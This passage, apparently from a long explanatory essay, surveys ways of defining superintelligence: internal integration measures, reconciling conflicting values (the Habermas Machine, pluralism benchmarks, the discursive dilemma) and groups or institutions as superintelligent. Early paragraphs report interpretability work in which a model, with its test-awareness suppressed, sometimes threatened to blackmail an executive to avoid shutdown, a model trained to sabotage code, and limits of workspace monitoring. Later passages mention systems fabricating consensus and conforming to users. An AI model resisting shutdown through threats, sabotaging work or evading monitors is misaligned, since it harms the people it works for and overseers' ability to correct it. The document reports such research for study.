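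Researchers could also change one fact and see what else changes. If a planner is told that the school is closed, its traffic estimate, route and timetable should all change. If only the traffic estimate changes, the planner isn't using its social reasoning to constrain the rest. In the swap experiments, researchers apply the same method inside a model by changing one representation and counting how many later operations respond correctly. To test the claim about prediction, they would measure integration on some combinations of skills and see whether it predicted success on combinations they had held back.

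Another internal measure is synergy, the information that several parts provide only when taken together. If two people each toss a coin, you have to see both coins to know whether the results match. Gurnee and colleagues cite work in which Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers of language models. But the two coins have perfect synergy without being intelligent, so the measure would have to predict success on real problems before it could support a claim about reasoning.

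A regulator who tests skills separately can seriously underestimate a system. If someone improved the switchboard's hand-offs from 80% to 99% after it was approved, it would become nearly twice as successful at the joint task, though no specialist had changed. Tests of dangerous work therefore need to include whole tasks as well as their parts. The switchboard is easier to monitor in one respect, because an overseer can record every message between its specialists but would need a tool to read the combining inside a single network.

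The Jacobian lens is an early tool of this kind. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it refused. Anthropic reports that "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The lens also showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" in a model trained to sabotage code, even when its output looked normal.

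Gurnee and colleagues do not consider monitoring the J-space sufficient for safety. Some plans may involve ideas that no single word names, and the lens could miss them. Harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might also become automatic and bypass the workspace, as ordinary skills already do. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French, but still continued it in fluent Spanish when asked.

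## Reconciling conflicting perspectives and values

Combining several ways of reasoning can help a planner get every bus out of a flooding town, but it doesn't settle what to do when people want different things. Suppose engineers could save the town by opening a levee and flooding thirty farms. The farmers and the townspeople could agree on every fact about the river and still disagree about whether to open the levee. On one view, the highest kind of intelligence includes the ability to understand the opposing standpoints in such conflicts and reach a judgement that does justice to them.

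Hardly anyone defines superintelligence entirely as the ability to reconcile conflicting perspectives and values. The philosopher David Pearce comes closest with his "full-spectrum superintelligence", but most of the relevant work is about wisdom, public debate or political neutrality.

### Wisdom as a way of handling viewpoints

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. The group includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Igor Grossmann. A revised version appeared as an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026.

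One account describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve. The values at stake may have no common scale, the choice may change what the chooser wants (as having a child often does), or nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes. People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories about what might happen and formal tools such as risk scores. These strategies often give conflicting advice. People manage them with a second level of strategies, which they use to look for missing information, choose between conflicting strategies and check that the result makes sense.

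Johnson and colleagues use the term "perspectival metacognition" for the part of this second level that deals with different standpoints. It includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, seeking other views, deferring to people who know more, and balancing conflicting interests. In one example, a leading cardiologist realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether his knowledge fits the case, and wisely adopts his view rather than a compromise because she concludes that he is right.

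Johnson and colleagues mention superintelligence only as a possible danger and don't say how wise a system would have to be to count as superintelligent. Achi Iseko (2025) criticises the usual concept of superintelligence more directly, in the *International Journal of Science Technology and Society*. Iseko analysed texts from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and interviewed twenty AI researchers, ethicists and other scholars. Iseko concludes that the usual concept favours optimisation, prediction and control over moral reasoning, understanding of relationships and knowledge that depends on a body or a place, and proposes a pluralist concept of machine intelligence, with broader benchmarks and more public participation. The argument concerns what researchers should value and test, and doesn't set a threshold for superintelligence. The interviews can show that some people in the field hold a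 view, but twenty are too few to show how common it is.

In these debates, "pluralism" can be a view about intelligence or about values. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses the word for the belief that intelligence consists of many abilities that depend on context and don't reduce to one universal measure. Someone can accept that and still think every moral question has one right answer.

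Bostrom's definition already covers the ability to reconcile people, since judges, diplomats and family counsellors do this in their work. But it doesn't require a system to use this ability fairly. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's standpoint better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to commit fraud. A definition that also requires a system to treat every side fairly includes a goal as well as an ability.

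### Understanding, weighing, compromising and refuting

People who praise reconciliation often conflate stating a view accurately, deciding how much weight it deserves, finding a compromise, and showing that one side is wrong. Which of these helps depends on the dispute. For instance, the reconciliation that Kim and colleagues counted in reasoning traces may involve only two attempts at the same arithmetic problem.

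Ann and Bob have a factual dispute about a quiz show. The host hides a car behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another and reveals a goat, and the player may switch to the remaining door. Ann says switching wins two times in three, and Bob says one time in two. Splitting the difference gives seven in twelve, which is wrong whichever of them is right.

Stating both views accurately helps much more than averaging them. Ann is right if the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, but Bob is right if the host opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat. Once they establish which game they are playing, a good judge says which of them is mistaken. Averaging two surveyors' measurements of the same field can improve the estimate, but that is a way of weighing evidence, not of being fair to the surveyors.

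A conflict of values may not involve any claim that can be refuted. One person believes that competent adults may choose when to die, and another believes that doctors must never kill. Evidence can correct their claims about how often patients feel pressured, but it can't show that either value is false. Weighing the two values is the difficult part, because there is no common scale for comparing them. A law that allows assisted dying only for the terminally ill gives each side part of what it wants, although both may think it wrong.

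The dispute over the levee could be a bargaining conflict. Suppose opening it would cost the farms £10 million and save the town £40 million. Any payment between those amounts leaves both sides better off than letting the town flood, and £25 million would divide the gain equally. Neither side is wrong about anything, so they need a compromise. But accurately describing the farmers' position could hurt them, because if the town knows they would accept £10 million, it may offer only £10.1 million. If one farmer would not flood his family's graves at any price, part of the dispute is about values.

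### Three judges and two premises

Even understanding every view perfectly may not produce a coherent combined view. The discursive dilemma, a puzzle about group decisions, shows why. Suppose a defendant must pay damages only if he had a valid contract and broke it. Three judges vote on each point.

| | P: valid contract | Q: he broke it | P and Q: he must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
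| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. They considered rules that turn individual judgements into group judgements and asked for three things:

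- The rule works for every combination of judgements, as long as each person's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- Everyone's vote counts equally.
- The group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition.

No such rule always gives the group complete and consistent judgements on P, Q, "P and Q" and their negations.

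The proof for three judges uses the fact that, under these conditions, only the number of judges who accept a proposition can matter. When two judges accept P, the third accepts not-P, and the group must accept exactly one of these propositions. So the rule must either accept propositions with two supporters and reject those with one, or do the reverse. The first option is majority rule, which fails in the example. The reverse rule rejects P and rejects Q but accepts "P and Q", which is also a contradiction.

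A superintelligence couldn't design such a rule either, because the theorem proves that none exists. But the theorem allows other procedures. The judges could vote on P and Q and derive the verdict, which makes the defendant pay. They could vote only on the verdict, which clears him but leaves the court without agreed reasons. They could also let one judge decide, or keep talking until their views form a pattern that majority voting can handle, since the theorem only rules out a rule of this kind that works for every possible pattern.

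The choice of procedure affects who wins. Suppose each of three judges has an independent 70% chance of being right about each premise. If the defendant did break a valid contract, voting on the premises makes him pay 61% of the time, while voting on the verdict does so 49% of the time. If the contract was valid but he kept it, voting on the premises clears him 83% of the time and voting on the verdict 89%. Which procedure is better depends on a value judgement about which mistake is worse.

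The theorem concerns rules for combining votes, so it restricts a system that claims only to report what the group thinks, but not one that reads the contract and reaches its own conclusion. In this case, the accurate report would be that the judges as a group have no single coherent view.

### Scoring the structure of an argument

Psychologists have a long-established scale for how people handle several viewpoints in speech and writing. Peter Suedfeld, Philip Tetlock and others developed the scoring of integrative complexity, in which trained readers rate a passage from 1 to 7. They look for differentiation, which means recognising more than one viewpoint or aspect of an issue, and for integration, which means connecting them. Even scores are for passages that fall between two of these levels:

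- 1: one view only, such as "Rent control is theft from landlords."
- 3: several views without a connection, such as "Rent control protects tenants, but it discourages building."
- 5: a connection between them, such as a trade-off between the security of today's tenants and the supply of homes for future ones.
- 7: a broader principle that organises the connections, for example an account of how planning law and migration change that trade-off.

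The scale measures an argument's structure, not its truth. A conspiracy theorist who combines three incompatible stories about the Moon landings into one elaborate plot could score higher than an engineer who says that people landed on the Moon in 1969.

The score also doesn't measure whether an argument is just. In a 1994 study of the American debate over slavery before the Civil War, Tetlock and colleagues found that moderate politicians, who would tolerate slavery in some places, scored higher than abolitionists. The moderates were trying to reconcile conflicting commitments, while the abolitionists refused to trade freedom for political peace. Few people would now say that this refusal made the abolitionists' judgement worse. A machine that scored 7 on every subject would have learned to write in a particular form, but it might not have good judgement.

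### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is designed to find common ground within a group. Its designers named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes experiments with the system.

Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and returns the winning statement. The members then criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised version in the same way. In the full procedure, the members also ranked several statements themselves. Each question took about 15 minutes.

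The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but there was no significant difference in how well the statements included the minority. Disagreement fell in groups with AI mediation but not in groups that discussed the topic without a mediator.

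A 56% preference is a small lead. A chess player who scores 56% against an opponent is only about 42 rating points stronger. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the system's designers, says the system's main promise is speed, fairness and scale, not superhuman mediation. The system writes a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

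The follow-up also reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The system weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers after the first round, but tended to give minorities more than their proportional share after the critiques. Whether this extra weight is a fault depends on what the group wants from a compromise.

The voting rule involves a similar choice. Suppose four members rate statement A 9 out of 10 and the fifth rates it 1, while all five rate statement B 6. A has the higher average, 7.4 against 6, but B is much better for the least satisfied member. Work on the 2022 version of the system explored both the average rating and the least satisfied member's rating as standards. The 2024 version used rankings, partly because using ratings treats one person's 9 as equal to another's and rewards people who exaggerate. Under rankings,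 A wins by four votes to one, whether the fifth member slightly dislikes A or can't bear it.

Critics also object to the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with free deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think people should structure a discussion around reaching it. A group that understands exactly why it disagrees may have deliberated very well, but the Habermas Machine would still search for a statement the group's members could endorse.

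Later work has tried to involve more people. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can process thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating that work to AI representatives. This would save time, but a representative would have to predict how someone would respond to arguments they had never heard.

### Whether model answers cover the reasonable views

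Other researchers test how well a model represents a range of views in a single answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An "Overton-pluralistic" model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. A steerable model adopts whichever perspective the user requests. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 60% of a country favoured a policy, a distributional model asked about it 100 times would support it about 60 times.

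Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the first aim into a score. They recruited 1,208 Americans, each of whom wrote an opinion on three of 60 questions, voted on other participants' opinions and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own view. A program grouped people who voted alike. The researchers counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5:

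Coverage of an answer = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over all questions. On gun control, for example, the program found six viewpoints, so an answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version counts the people who hold each viewpoint, so the same answer would score about 0.66 if 66% of participants held those two views.

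The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. The best answers from all eight together covered only 69% of the viewpoints. On the weighted version, only DeepSeek V3 did better than an imaginary answer that represented just the largest group on each question. The cut-off may make the models look worse than they are, because an average rating of 3.9 counts the same as a rating of 1. Moving it barely changed the models' ranking, but it could change the share of viewpoints they seem to cover. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also far from the newest.

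Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked whether opposing sides would approve of the same answer. To find a neutral answer, they first rule out any answer if an alternative would satisfy one side more without satisfying the other less. They then choose the remaining answer with the most equal approval from the two sides. Their study had 7,434 American participants and covered 20 political issues, with 200 questions based on Reddit posts. Approval ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

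| Type of answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People who would have preferred an answer on their own side approved of the balanced answer only a little less. That is encouraging, but its approval score of 0.68 is lukewarm, between "neutral" (0.5) and "agree" (0.75). On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one.

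Coverage and approval can conflict. Adding a viewpoint can only help an answer's OvertonScore, as Stray and colleagues point out, but it may annoy people who hold another view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with better coverage tended to seem more politically slanted in an earlier study, with a correlation of −0.41, though with only seven models this could easily be a coincidence. Neither measure shows whether a model can weigh the views it describes. For example, an answer could list all six positions on gun control and satisfy everyone who holds them without helping a legislator decide how to vote.

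### A superhuman score without an answer key

Some parts of reconciliation can be checked objectively. In the economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, someone writes as an opponent would, and people on that side try to tell the imitation from the real thing. A system that could pass this test for any group would be better than almost anyone at representing views, although the test can't measure further improvement once nobody can tell the difference. Facts can show whether a system was right to reject one side of a factual dispute. Evaluators can also check whether both parties prefer a compromise to no agreement, whether another deal would have been better for both, and whether they still keep to the compromise years later. In the levee case, a payment of £25 million passes the first of these three checks and £45 million fails it.

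There is no answer key for weighing values. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving systems detailed new dilemmas and scoring both their reasoning and their conclusions, using human raters or AI raters that agree with them. This could identify a system that reasons as well as a wise person. It is less useful above that level, because raters may miss what makes one answer better than another. A club chess player would have similar trouble judging which of two world champions is better, although the champions could settle it by playing each other.

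Approval creates a different problem, because a system can increase it by changing people's minds. If everyone accepted a system's judgements after talking to it, the system might be extremely wise or extremely persuasive. Evaluators could check whether its verdict changes when they swap the names of the parties or the order of their arguments. A system that fails this test is biased, but passing proves little, because a system that always sided with the taller party would also pass.

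The meaning of a superhuman score at reconciling conflicting values depends partly on whether moral truths exist. If they do, a superhuman judge would be right more often than the best people, but nobody would have an independent way to check. If they don't, the score could mean at most that people on every side, after long reflection and without manipulation, would prefer its judgements to those of any human judge. Evaluators could begin to test this high standard, but no judge might be able to meet it, because some people might still disagree after any amount of reflection.

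### False balance, conformity and whose views count

Aiming for equal approval is dangerous when one side has the facts wrong. If half a village believes its well is safe and a laboratory finds arsenic in it, an answer that pleases both groups could leave people drinking the water. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect that scrutiny from opposing sides would also encourage accuracy in factual disputes, but leave those disputes to future research.

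Participants complained of false balance even on questions of values. One objected that school vouchers were simply wrong and that there was no other side to consider. Such a complaint may come from good moral judgement or from intolerance, and an approval score does not distinguish between the two.

A system under pressure to find agreement may also invent it. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) reports a test with 33 people that included a zero-sum conflict. One system produced a compromise that the debate didn't support, and another reported that the parties had not agreed. About three quarters of the participants judged the report of disagreement more faithful to the evidence. They also trusted it more, at 3.27 out of 5 against 2.45. In a dispute about energy, where agreement was more feasible, trust in the two systems was similar. The test was small, but it suggests that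 people can value an honest report of failure over a smooth but unsupported compromise, at least when they can compare the two.

Groups of models have a related weakness, which is that they can overstate consensus. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares them with human groups that discussed the same problem, and includes a control in which no model sees the others' messages. The control matters because shared training alone may lead copies of one model to agree, without any pressure to conform. Ten copies that agree are therefore much weaker evidence than ten people who reached the same conclusion separately.

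Models can also conform to their users. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* finds that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. Users who most need to see opposing arguments may therefore be less likely to get them.

Any coverage score also depends on who decides which views are reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that these people determine whose window a benchmark measures. Three quarters of the questions in the OvertonScore study came from a dataset with contributors around the world, but only Americans answered them. The *Roadmap* counts an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or many people agree with it. By the second standard, support for women's right to vote would once have counted as unreasonable in many countries.

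Asking more people helps only if they are well chosen. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of AGI contain hidden value judgements, and proposes more democratic ways to imagine machine intelligence. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to participate in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, found that these projects shared several mostly unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A company that picks the participants, the questions and the method of counting can strongly influence the result without changing anyone's answer.

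Tessler and colleagues describe a slower process that worked well. The United States spent about 20 years revising its rules for allocating donated kidneys, with many rounds of public consultation. The resulting formula weighs ten factors, and doctors and patients widely praised it. An AI mediator might draft a similar formula in an afternoon, but patients might be less willing to accept it if they hadn't taken part.

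Johnson and colleagues worry that aligning AI with today's values would make those values harder to improve. They suggest aligning it with good strategies for reasoning instead, and argue that wise machines would be safer because they would notice their own ignorance and balance competing interests. They also point out that people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good. This is weak evidence about machines, since in people both traits might come from shared emotions or from the need to keep a good reputation. Johnson and colleagues accept that machine wisdom might turn out very different from human wisdom.

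One strategy for handling conflicting norms is a bias towards inaction, where a system avoids any action that risks harm according to any of the norms. This is sensible if the system can wait for people to decide, but not if waiting would itself cause harm, such as when the system controls a levee and must act to stop a rising river from flooding a town.

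## Groups and institutions as superintelligent

People usually settle public disputes through councils, courts and elections, not by consulting one wise person. Some writers think such institutions are already superintelligent.

Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes today's groups and institutions because they are among the systems that a collective superintelligence has to outperform. He wrote in his 2014 book that any present-day group would need very great enhancement to qualify. People who call institutions superintelligent usually compare them with a single person instead.

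### Superintelligence that already exists

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, made the broadest claim of this kind in a November 2025 talk. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own".

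Taken literally, that is a very low bar. Two people who each know half of a safe's combination can open it together but not alone, yet nobody would call the pair superintelligent. Weyl also said that a technological system's intelligence depends less on completing tasks as a person would than on monitoring itself and responding to new information by an internal logic. His account therefore measures self-regulation instead of performance. Even a thermostat regulates itself a little, and the account doesn't specify how much is enough.

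Weyl's examples are more useful as advice about design. Under Japan's Kaizen system, factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. He also stressed common knowledge, or what everyone knows that everyone else knows. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but they can't act on it together until a child laughs. On this account, progress would include AI that helps members of a group learn what they need to know about one another's work and opinions.

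Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence is relational, meaning it arises from interaction between different perspectives. They point out that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life, such as larger groups of primates, language, writing, law and bureaucracy. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the whole economy, and conclude that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

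Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents (models that plan and act over many steps, often using other software). An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and combine their results. Any copy that got stuck could do the same. This is a forecast of what will cause superintelligence, not a definition of it. They even doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, which leaves no threshold for superintelligence.

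Evans and colleagues call the idea of a single, self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong", but the history they describe is weak evidence for that claim. Most human progress had to come from culture and organisation because people have never been able to enlarge their brains or run them faster, whereas developers can enlarge a model, speed it up or redesign it. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that changes to a system's basic design could matter far more for AI than genetic changes did for people over the same kind of process. The society-of-thought experiments, which Evans and colleagues also cite, do not settle whether a model's reasoning contains several perspectives.

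### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) replaces the single superintelligent agent with "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task with limited time and resources. Together, these systems could do everything a superintelligent agent could, because one of the services would be to develop new services.

For example, one service could propose floor plans for a hospital, another could check them for fire safety, and a third could estimate the cost. People would choose between the results. None of the services would need the goal of building a hospital, or any goal that lasted beyond its task.

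Drexler describes how superintelligent capability might be organised, and his collection of services could meet Bostrom's general definition if it counts as one intellect. It could also meet much of Goldfeder and colleagues' standard for adaptation, since its skill at a new task depends on how fast it can develop a service for that task. Its performance on joint tasks depends on how well the services work together, as with the ten specialists and the switchboard.

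This is also the main difficulty for Drexler's view of safety. A hospital director coordinating 300 services might prefer to hand the whole job to one agent that pursues the director's aims for years. Drexler accepts that people could build such agents, but argues that they can get most of the benefits without doing so. Competition may still push people towards agents if they are faster or cheaper.

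### Corporations, markets and science

Kuipers (2012) calls corporations intelligent agents that people already share the world with. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* adds that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations have great power to achieve them. These are good reasons to treat a corporation as an agent, but they provide little evidence on whether it greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. The same essay reports that the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser said organisations fail this test because they are less versatile than people.

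The most detailed comparison is *Corporations vs. superintelligences* on Arbital, the reference site where Yudkowsky published much of his work on AI safety. It says corporations are strongly superhuman at tasks that many people can work on in parallel. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. At other tasks, corporations are roughly as good as people or worse. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would not have played Go much better than its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a large online team calling itself "the World".

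Groups are faster than individuals at some tasks but not others. Robert Miles, in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, distinguishes throughput (how much work a system finishes in a given time) from latency (how long it takes to finish one thing). Ten people can add up a thousand numbers much faster than one person, because each can take a hundred. They can't split up a simulation of a thousand seconds this way, because whoever works on the hundredth second needs the result of the ninety-ninth. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but the company has to think about theft beforehand, which may have taken months.

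A corporation also has a less impressive kind of breadth, which comes from its members' individual skills. It can write a novel by employing a novelist, but the novel will be no better than she can make it. If a group gets credit for everything its members can do alone, every large group is about as good as people at nearly everything, but Bostrom's definition requires much more.

Whether a company counts as superintelligent can also depend on whether its computers count as part of it. The essay on organisations includes them, while Miles excludes AI to keep the comparison simple. A chess club with a laptop can beat any grandmaster, but only because of the laptop. Similarly, if a company met Bostrom's definition just by buying a superintelligent program, that would be no evidence about the abilities of groups themselves.

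Markets are better than corporations at combining scattered information but even less versatile. If frost destroys a third of Brazil's coffee, the price rises, some people switch to tea, and farmers in Vietnam plant more coffee. None of them needs to know about the frost, and no individual could direct all those decisions as well. But a market can't prove a theorem or comfort a patient, except in the sense that someone can pay a person to do it. Arbital also distinguishes the market from the companies traded on it. A large company's stock price may be a very good forecast even if the company acts foolishly, and the price often falls after it does.

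The scientific community does better than either on breadth of knowledge, since it produces results in thousands of fields that no individual could master. But it doesn't run cities, win lawsuits or negotiate treaties, so it doesn't meet the requirement to excel in virtually all domains. It may also make poor use of extra members. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't keep up with most of what others publish. A researcher who had worked on graphene replied that the first experiments on it were simple and later ones were far harder.

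Both explanations fit a fall in discoveries per scientist, and the estimate of that fall depends on someone's list of significant advances. Which explanation is right matters for Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence. Better organisation could make science vastly more productive without making any scientist cleverer if poor organisation is the main problem, but it would help much less if the remaining problems are harder.

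### Insights no member could reach

A stronger objection is that people of a given ability cannot come up with some ideas, however many of them work together. In *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that no number of chimpanzees could learn to write as a team, and no number of ordinary eight-year-olds could beat a chess grandmaster. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded.

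The comparison with Einstein is a little unfair to groups because it leaves him out of the scientific community he belonged to. That community also developed the mathematics he needed, which his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him find, and its astronomers tested his theory during an eclipse. The community did more than Einstein could have done alone, but it relied on him for the central idea, and another thousand average physicists might not have replaced him.

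Miles illustrates the problem with a simple model. Each person proposes an idea, and the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The team keeps the best one. The expected quality is then:

| Team size | Expected quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

Going from one person to ten adds 31 points, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 15. Even eight billion people would reach only about 228, so a single system whose ideas had an average quality of 250 would usually beat the best idea from all of humanity. Miles quotes lower scores for groups, about 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000, which would fit a standard deviation of about 10.

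Miles acknowledges that the model overstates the abilities of groups in two ways. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, although colleagues often think alike. It also assumes that a team can recognize the best idea, although a team can miss it. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that helped it win the game, but a commentator took the move for a mistake. A committee of human players would probably have rejected the move.

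A group can get around the second limit when it can test an idea without understanding it. Doctors can learn from a trial that a drug works long before anyone knows why. Testing helps much less with a military strategy or a constitution, which people may be able to try only once.

The model also leaves out how people build on one another's ideas. No individual could have invented the smartphone from scratch, and picking the best of eight billion separate proposals would not have produced one either. So groups can reach results that no member could reach alone, if they can get there in steps that some member can take and others can check. Alexander's objection is strongest for results that require one very large step.

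### When the comparison class is a group

Whether an institution counts as superintelligent depends heavily on what it is compared with. Boeing is superhuman at designing aircraft when compared with one person, but it can't be far ahead of the best existing group, because it may be that group. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence uses the second comparison. The best institution in the world can therefore never qualify, because it would have to vastly outperform itself.

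A standard that refers to "current" systems also changes as those systems improve. Bostrom notes that humanity's present collective intelligence could look close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. With AI, the standard could change much faster. If a network of agents vastly outperformed every institution in 2030 and a hundred companies had equally good networks by 2031, the first network would no longer outperform everything else, even though it was as capable as before. The fixed date in Genewein and colleagues' definition avoids this problem.

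An AI system can meet a standard set by a group without any of its members being exceptional. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of AGIs, each about as intelligent as a person but running orders of magnitude faster. They find it hard to argue that such a leap would not amount to superintelligence. They chose a high standard because an AI system may consist of many instances working at once, and if the standard is high enough, it matters little whether those instances count as one intellect or many.

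A group is usually a better comparison than an individual for judging how dangerous an AI is. An AI that tried to seize a country's power grid would face engineers, police and a government, so it could be better than every individual at every task and still lose. Comparing it with one person would overstate its power, just as comparing a corporation with one person overstates the corporation's.

### A hundred and one judges

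The clearest argument for groups is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 judges vote on a question with two possible answers, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has the probability

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 101 judges are right. The total is about 0.98, so a group of mediocre judges is very likely to reach the right verdict.

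If the judges are instead 101 copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Many cases fall in between. For example, the judges might all give the same answer to half of the questions, with 60% of those answers right, and make independent mistakes on the rest.

| Judges | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3, independent | 65% |
| 11, independent | 75% |
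| 101, independent | 98% |
| 101, always agreeing on half the questions | 79% |
| 101, identical | 60% |

In the mixed case, extra judges could not raise the figure above 80%, because they would add nothing on half of the questions. Independence can also make the group less accurate. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent judges would be right about 2% of the time, while identical judges would still be right 40% of the time.

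Many instances of one AI model resemble the mixed case. A model's output is usually partly random, so instances can make different errors in a long calculation, and taking the most common answer may correct them. But if the model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe, a thousand instances may all repeat the mistake. Telling one instance to act as a sceptic can change which questions it generates, but only different documents, tools or experiments can give it information that the others lack. Genewein and colleagues treat as an open question how far a group of similar language models can outperform its members working separately.

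Identical errors matter less when someone can check the answers. If 101 independent attempts at a proof each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, and a program that checks proofs can find it. If the attempts are identical, however, the chance remains 5%.

Unlike human colleagues, copies can also share everything one of them has learned, and a manager can create a thousand more when work arrives. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI chief executive could, in some literal sense, talk to every employee, so a company might need far fewer layers of management. These advantages help a group coordinate, but they don't correct a shared mistake and may spread it faster.

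### A general factor for groups

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. A single factor explained about 43% of the variation in performance, similar to what psychologists find for individuals. The groups' scores were only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of their members, and more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

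In three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences in group intelligence, and that taking turns made no measurable difference (*Smart groups of smart people*, 2017). Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued in the same year that existing data gave little support for a general factor of group intelligence.

A later meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. It supported the general factor and found that how a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skill did. It had much more data than either side in the earlier dispute, although Woolley and her co-author Thomas Malone had also worked on the original study. Thomson's objection to a single general ability in individuals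 applies here too, because scores would be correlated even without a general factor if, for example, the tasks all rewarded clear speech.

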